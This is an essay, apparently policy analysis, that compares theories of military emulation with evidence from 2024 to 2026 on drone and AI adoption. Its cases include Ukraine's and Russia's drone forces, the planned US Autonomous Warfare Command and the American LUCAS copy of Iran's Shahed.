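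In the other scenario, the most valuable uses depend on military research or on computing that few can afford, so the leading countries stay ahead. An algorithm that coordinates a whole battle has no close civilian equivalent. Even image recognition needs extra protection in wartime, when an enemy will try to hack or deceive it. Under these conditions, Horowitz expected competition to concentrate among powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and most other countries to fall behind.

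Both could happen at once, since sorting images and managing battles are different uses with different costs. Horowitz's framework is more useful for comparing such uses than for predicting how fast "military AI" as a whole will spread. He also expects governments to race in either case, because they fear a rival will gain a lasting lead or because they want to keep up. They cannot observe a rival's progress in AI as easily as they can watch it build an aircraft carrier, so they may assume the worst. This complicates Resende-Santos's idea that states wait for proven effectiveness, because some may copy capabilities they only suspect a rival has.

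### Project Maven and the X-47B

Horowitz illustrates the organizational side with two American programs. One, Project Maven, was meant to develop algorithms to analyze drone video, a task similar to tagging holiday photographs. It helped the military do an existing job faster. No high-status group stood to lose its role, and the armed services did not have to reorganize.

The X-47B was an experimental drone that could autonomously take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. A stealthy armed successor could have taken over missions that pilots fly. Instead of funding one, the Navy spent the money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft, including the piloted F-35 fighter. Horowitz attributes the decision to bureaucratic resistance and warns that it may come to look like an early sign of American decline.

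Comparing the two programs cannot show that pilots' status was decisive, because the programs also differed in other ways. Maven was software for drones the military already flew, while an armed successor to the X-47B would have been a new and expensive aircraft with uncertain prospects in combat. However, the choice of the MQ-25 favors Horowitz's explanation over a general distrust of machines. The Navy accepted a drone on its carriers, but in a supporting role, much as the Royal Navy first accepted aircraft as spotters for its battleships.

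### Complex weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2019) also argue, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, that weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter jets. This challenges the realist assumption, described in The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019), that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers.

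Very small faults can ruin a modern aircraft. The Gillis point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. In War on the Rocks, they cite 5.9 defects per thousand lines of software as a relatively small rate. At that rate, a million-line program would contain 5,900 defects, and modern fighters have several million lines. Stolen plans do not show a rival's engineers how to find and fix such problems.

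Horowitz had accepted part of this in 2018, when he listed complexity among the reasons that military AI might be hard to copy. But he regarded stealth as an outlier, harder to imitate than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries. China has also since fielded large numbers of J-20 stealth fighters, so complexity seems to have delayed China rather than stopped it. For AI, the argument is strongest for software that has to work inside a complicated aircraft or ship. It is weaker for a program that runs on cheap hardware, because a copy will run much like the original.

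### The example of electrification

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, take the comparison with electricity more seriously than most. They argue that general-purpose technologies change militaries through many separate improvements and by making industry more productive, and that the largest effects take decades. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work, which happened in the United States in the 1920s, about forty years after the main inventions.

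Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and British warships carried wireless by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Under Horowitz's theory, one would expect this kind of delay.

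Ding and Dafoe also claim that such technologies favor militaries that can draw on a broad civilian base of industry and skilled engineers. They compare Britain with Russia, whose navy jammed Japanese radio as early as 1904. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and bought a lot of electrical equipment, but the country had few electrical specialists and depended on foreign suppliers. In 1914 German forces could follow Russian plans over the radio, and they took about 100,000 prisoners at Tannenberg.

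General backwardness could explain this too, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and some designs as good as any foreign ones. The comparison is clever but not conclusive, because weak industry held back Russia's submarines as well. They relied on German engines, and the war cut off the supply.

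For AI, Ding and Dafoe conclude that a large number of competent engineers will matter more than a few star researchers. Counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, they suggest that AI may not have its largest military effects until around the 2050s. This seems to contradict Horowitz's fast scenario, partly because he is measuring something different. He asks how soon other militaries can get the technology, while Ding and Dafoe do not consider a military to have adopted electricity just because it owns a dynamo. Horowitz also expects the way militaries use AI to matter more than whether they have it.

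The date is the least certain part of their argument. They acknowledge that the wait may have become shorter with each new general-purpose technology. AI may shorten it further because, unlike the electric motor, it can write software and so do some of the engineering needed to put it to use. That would also reduce the advantage of countries with many engineers, but it would not make senior officers more willing to give up their authority.

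## How military AI has spread, compared with what the theories predict

The theories give different answers about who should adopt military AI first, whom they should copy, how completely and how fast.

| | First adopters | Model | Extent | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waltz** | Rival great powers | The most capable and ingenious country | Not specified | Quick |
| **Resende-Santos** | The most threatened states | A military that has proved effective, above all in a major war | Greater under more threat | Faster under more threat |
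| **Theories of legitimacy** | Any state that wants to look modern | The most admired military | Outward forms more than practice | Unrelated to threat |
| **Horowitz** | States with money and flexible militaries | Whoever first demonstrates the innovation | Limited by organization | Fast if military AI stays close to commercial AI, slow if not |
| **Ding and Dafoe** | Countries with many competent engineers | Not specified | Many separate improvements | Decades for the largest effects |

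Horowitz, like Ding and Dafoe, wrote specifically about AI. The other rows are extrapolations from what Waltz, Resende-Santos and the sociologists wrote about earlier armies and weapons. No published study seems to apply Resende-Santos's conditions directly to AI.

Most of the evidence since 2022 concerns drones, which do not necessarily use AI. In Ukraine, for example, soldiers usually steer small attack drones themselves by watching video from the drone's camera. But drones are an obvious place to put AI, and the organizations that militaries have built for piloted drones will probably run the autonomous ones too.

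### Drone forces in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones before Russia did. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered this in a decree of February 6, 2024, according to The Insider (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile. A second decree in June established the branch and its command, according to Parfonov's *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization* (2026). In August Russia's defense minister, Andrei Belousov, founded Rubicon, an elite center that develops drones, trains crews and fights. In October he still seemed undecided about a separate branch, judging by Long War Journal's *Russia announces plans to form Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024). By December he had a plan for one. Russia set up the branch's headquarters on March 1, 2025, about thirteen months after Ukraine's first decree, whereas Argentina took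 more than a decade to answer Chile's reforms.

There is decent evidence that Russia copied Ukraine on purpose. Its drone branch has the same name as Ukraine's, as TWZ's *Russia Creates New Military Branch Dedicated To Drone Warfare* points out. *Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, lists a reverse-engineering group among the center's departments. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Ukraine has usually introduced new drones first and that Russia often copies them and scales them up more effectively.

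Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in a May 2026 interview that the Russians were copying his organization's "existing franchise" (The Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, though he granted that they had some experience of their own. When Vladimir Putin announced Russia's unmanned systems branch, he said that Russia knew how its enemy operated but was not lagging behind (Kizilov, 2025, *Putin announces creation of unmanned systems forces in Russia*). His denial is weak evidence, since few leaders would credit the enemy in the middle of a war.

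Some of the evidence that Russia emulated Ukraine is weaker than it looks. The Russian journal *Military Thought* described the structure of Ukraine's drone forces in detail in 2026, a year after Russia had set up its own headquarters. FPRI calls Rubicon partly a reaction to Ukraine's "Drone Line" program, but Ukraine expanded that program only at the end of 2024, after Rubicon's founding. Rubicon also addressed problems in Russia's own forces, where good drone units were scattered, did not share what they learned, and in some cases depended on volunteers for money. An army with these problems might centralize its drones without copying another country.

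Ukraine and Russia have also used the same name for different things. Ukraine's Drone Line consists of five regiments and brigades that reinforce the troops at the front and were meant to extend the zone of constant drone attack from 10 to 15 kilometers beyond it. In 2025 a Russian army began its own "Drone Line", which divided 32 kilometers of front into eighteen sectors in two belts, one for hitting troops and one for hitting supplies, with 560 drones a day for the farther belt. Other Russian armies drew their belts differently. Russia seems to have copied the idea of a separate branch and many individual drones and tactics, but worked out much of the organization for itself. This fits Resende-Santos's theory, since he expects hybrids.

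### Copying before anyone has won

His condition of proven effectiveness fits less well. Russia copied Ukraine while the two were still at war, so officials had counts of hits, rather than a victory, as evidence of what worked. The Russian military keeps statistics on how well each type of drone works. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that Ukrainian drones struck more than 105,200 targets in February 2026.

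According to Syrskyi, the separate drone branch carried out only a quarter of those strikes. The rest presumably came from drone crews elsewhere in the armed forces, so it is unclear whether the branch was the part most worth copying. Rubicon's results are mixed as well. It helped Russia retake the Kursk region and made it hard for Ukrainian brigades to supply their positions, but Russia achieved no breakthrough in 2025. The condition could still hold if good performance in battle counted as proof, but it would then be much easier to satisfy, because almost any long war includes some impressive performances.

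The model being copied also keeps changing, so an army that only copies will tend to get what worked a few months ago. Chile could spend years learning a Prussian system that stayed roughly the same. Kyiv Post reports that a Russian soldier told Putin that new Ukrainian drones used frequencies his unit's detectors could not pick up. Putin replied that Russia needed a system that would respond flexibly and stay a step ahead.

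Threat better explains timing, since the two countries at war moved first. But Ukraine, which was in the most danger, innovated instead of copying another military, as Gustavo Dall'Agnol would expect and Taliaferro would not. Ukraine may also have had little choice, because no foreign army had fought this kind of war.

### The planned American command

The United States acted later. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be established by October 1, 2027. He presented it partly as a lesson from Ukraine, which he said showed the need for a system built to adapt rather than for any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve equipment together in short cycles. Rubicon similarly takes drones directly from manufacturers and tells them what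 to fix.

This is learning from Ukraine, but hardly emulation in Resende-Santos's sense. Hegseth proposed a command rather than a separate branch. It would have a four-star commander and some powers that normally belong to the armed services, which makes it look more like the existing US Special Operations Command than anything in Ukraine. The services would set up their own component commands, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

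Hegseth also credited cheap computing and commercial manufacturing with spreading precise, low-cost weapons (quoted in Chastain, 2026, *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare*). Those changes affect every military, so militaries would probably have come to resemble each other somewhat even if nobody had studied Ukraine.

By December 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated November 30 and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In the memo, the two people leading the preparations set a deadline of January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander. Such a command needs authorization from Congress, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act.

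### The American copy of Iran's Shahed

In the clearest case of deliberate copying, a strong state copied a weak one. Iran's Shahed-136 is a cheap, long-range drone that explodes on its target. A US official told the defense news site TWZ that the US military had obtained one and reverse-engineered it, and that the American version, called LUCAS, "pretty much follows the Shahed design". TWZ's *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran* gives the price of LUCAS as about $35,000. The United States first used LUCAS in combat on February 28, 2026, against Iran, as Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*.

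In Waltz's terms, the United States had the capability here, while Iran had the ingenuity. Iran had not won a major war with the Shahed either, but it had shown that the drone could cost more to shoot down than to build, since one Patriot interceptor costs an estimated $4 million. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) calls the American copy a tacit recognition that American industry had fallen behind in cheap weapons.

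Adopting LUCAS required little change in the US military. The first unit had about two dozen troops, within special operations, and no pilots lost their jobs to the drone. LUCAS is therefore close to the kind of innovation that Horowitz expected to spread fastest but did not test, one that is cheap and requires little organizational change. Yet the US deployed it only in late 2025, although Russia had been firing Shaheds at Ukraine since 2022. The US could surely have built a similar drone sooner, so the delay seems to reflect a lack of interest. Until the deployment, the US military had publicly treated such drones as targets for testing and training, and LUCAS itself was developed from a target drone.

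The case involves very little AI, so it is evidence about how cheap airframes spread and only indirectly about AI. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. US Central Command describes LUCAS as able to operate autonomously, but an ordinary autopilot would fit that description. In December 2025 Colonel Nicholas Law, who was overseeing experiments with LUCAS, still described automated target recognition as something for later tests, according to Schauer (2025) in *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*.

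### Drones that choose targets

Russia provides better evidence about AI itself. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia was using a strike drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets on its own. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) adds that Russian developers increasingly relied on Chinese components to put AI into drones. On July 6, 2026, a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. It is hard to establish which such weapon came first, but Dubow's more relevant point here is that Russia managed this while trailing in AI.

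Russia has relied partly on other countries' technology. It has used American-built AI in developing drones, according to *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* (Tucker, 2026). *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic on Russian operators who hand espionage and weapons work over to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. All this supports Horowitz's first scenario, in which military AI spreads quickly through commercial AI.

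Russia's autonomous drone doesn't fit easily with Ding and Dafoe's argument. They would expect Russia's shortage of civilian engineers to hold it back, as it did with radio before 1914. Imported parts and software seem to have made up for some of that shortage. But Ding and Dafoe were writing about armies that use AI throughout, which is far more than fielding one autonomous drone.

### Software and force structure

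The United States, by contrast, has plenty of AI but has difficulty getting it into its forces. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the AI governance research group GovAI, identifies eight bottlenecks. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He finds that AI plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and in helping commanders decide, but expects wider adoption to be harder, especially in physical systems such as autonomous drones.

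This is close to Horowitz's contrast between Project Maven and the X-47B. The study covers one country and uses drones as its main example, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from organization and how much from building reliable machines. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also treats integration as a harder test than invention.

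Buying software can be slow as well. Militaries designed their purchasing rules for hardware, as Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The US Air Force, for example, conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first ones in 2011. A purchase normally starts with defining a need, followed by specifications, bids, a contract, delivery and review. With AI these steps often overlap and repeat, because developers keep changing the product after the military starts using it. Some governments now work more closely with suppliers, buy in shorter rounds and try new ways of checking that a system is safe and lawful.

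Goussac and Boulanin trace the rush to adopt military AI to strategic competition and lessons from recent wars, much as a neorealist would, but they also examine lobbying by industry. Sellers played a part in earlier military emulation too, as Brazil's French mission shows. Buyers may find them harder to resist with AI. A general can watch an aircraft fly, but hype can hide what an AI program actually does, and militaries are short of people who could tell.

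Reorganizing a military is harder than changing its purchasing rules, but Russia has done it faster than Horowitz's theory would suggest for a large and conservative force. Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later. The whole drone branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025, with a target of 165,000 for the end of 2026. According to Parfonov, some units are forming ahead of schedule, and Russia plans to expand the branch to nearly 210,000 people eventually.

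War explains much of Russia's speed, as danger did in Chile. Russia also created new organizations instead of converting old ones, so no established branch had to agree to change its habits. FPRI finds that Rubicon has partly compensated for the slow adaptation of the ordinary forces. The American command would presumably do something similar.

The method has drawbacks. Rubicon lowered its standards to grow and took drone crews from ordinary regiments, which probably left those regiments weaker. The same thing happened when Ukraine expanded its Drone Line. Rivals within the military have tried several times to reduce Rubicon or take away its research center, and its first commander left for another drone brigade with about 600 of its people. The Russian plans also need 77.7 billion rubles, about $900 million, that the 2025–2026 budget did not include. Few of the new posts have much to do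 with AI. Rubicon's seven departments have about 270 people in total, and computer vision and AI are two of the thirteen groups in one department.

### Convergence and prestige

China's stated aims fit the prediction that competition makes militaries alike. In its 2019 defense white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Chinese companies have also shown drones that look much like the Shahed. However, when China reorganized its military in April 2024, it created separate forces for space, cyberspace and information, but not for drones. Russia's planners, by contrast, want more than 200 drone battalions inside their ground units by 2028. Both countries want more autonomous weapons, but they are organizing for them differently, perhaps because only Russia is fighting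 a land war.

The phrase "algorithmic bipolarity" suggests a world in which the United States and China lead in AI and every other country depends on one or the other. Russia only partly fits this description. It is behind both countries in AI, but it draws on technology from each. Although Russia is politically much closer to China, its drone developers use American-built AI as well as Chinese components.

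Copying for prestige would be most likely to show up in official documents. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and NATO have all adopted principles for responsible military AI. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states apply such commitments when they buy AI. That difficulty may reflect the gap between formal statements and practice that sociologists describe, but it could also result from secrecy. The drone forces are harder to explain by prestige, since Russia and Ukraine use theirs in battle every day. China is the most uncertain case. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders must judge what its military AI can do mostly from documents, parades and exercises.

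### What speeds and slows the spread

Open-weight models favor Horowitz's fast scenario most clearly. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it, change it and keep it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) names such releases as one way for weaker states and armed groups to get capable AI, but leaves open when this might happen. Cheap computing also favors the fast scenario for AI that runs on a drone. The cost of training the most advanced models favors Horowitz's second scenario for any military use that depends on having the best model.

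States hostile to the United States also learn from each other. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge. Iran transferred its Shahed drone design to Russia, which makes its own versions, and TWZ notes reports that Russia is helping North Korea produce them in return for North Korean support against Ukraine. These exchanges spread weapons quickly but only among partners, so they fall somewhere between the two scenarios.

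Much of what these countries pass on is practical skill, which people still teach in person, as German instructors did in Chile. Mexican drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The attacks had multiplied well before those reports, so training in Ukraine cannot have started the trend. Kempkey and colleagues stress that the knowledge transferred so far concerns human skill rather than AI.

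Suppliers can still slow the spread, as Russia found with German submarine engines in 1914. In February 2026 Ukraine's defense minister persuaded Elon Musk to disable the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using, and Russian drone crews lost much of their communications. Zelensky has implied that China restricts drone sales to Ukraine and Europe but not to Russia. Such control favors the second scenario, because it leaves other countries dependent on the suppliers' permission. Suppliers can withhold satellite links, components and AI that a company runs on its own computers, but not a model that someone has already downloaded.
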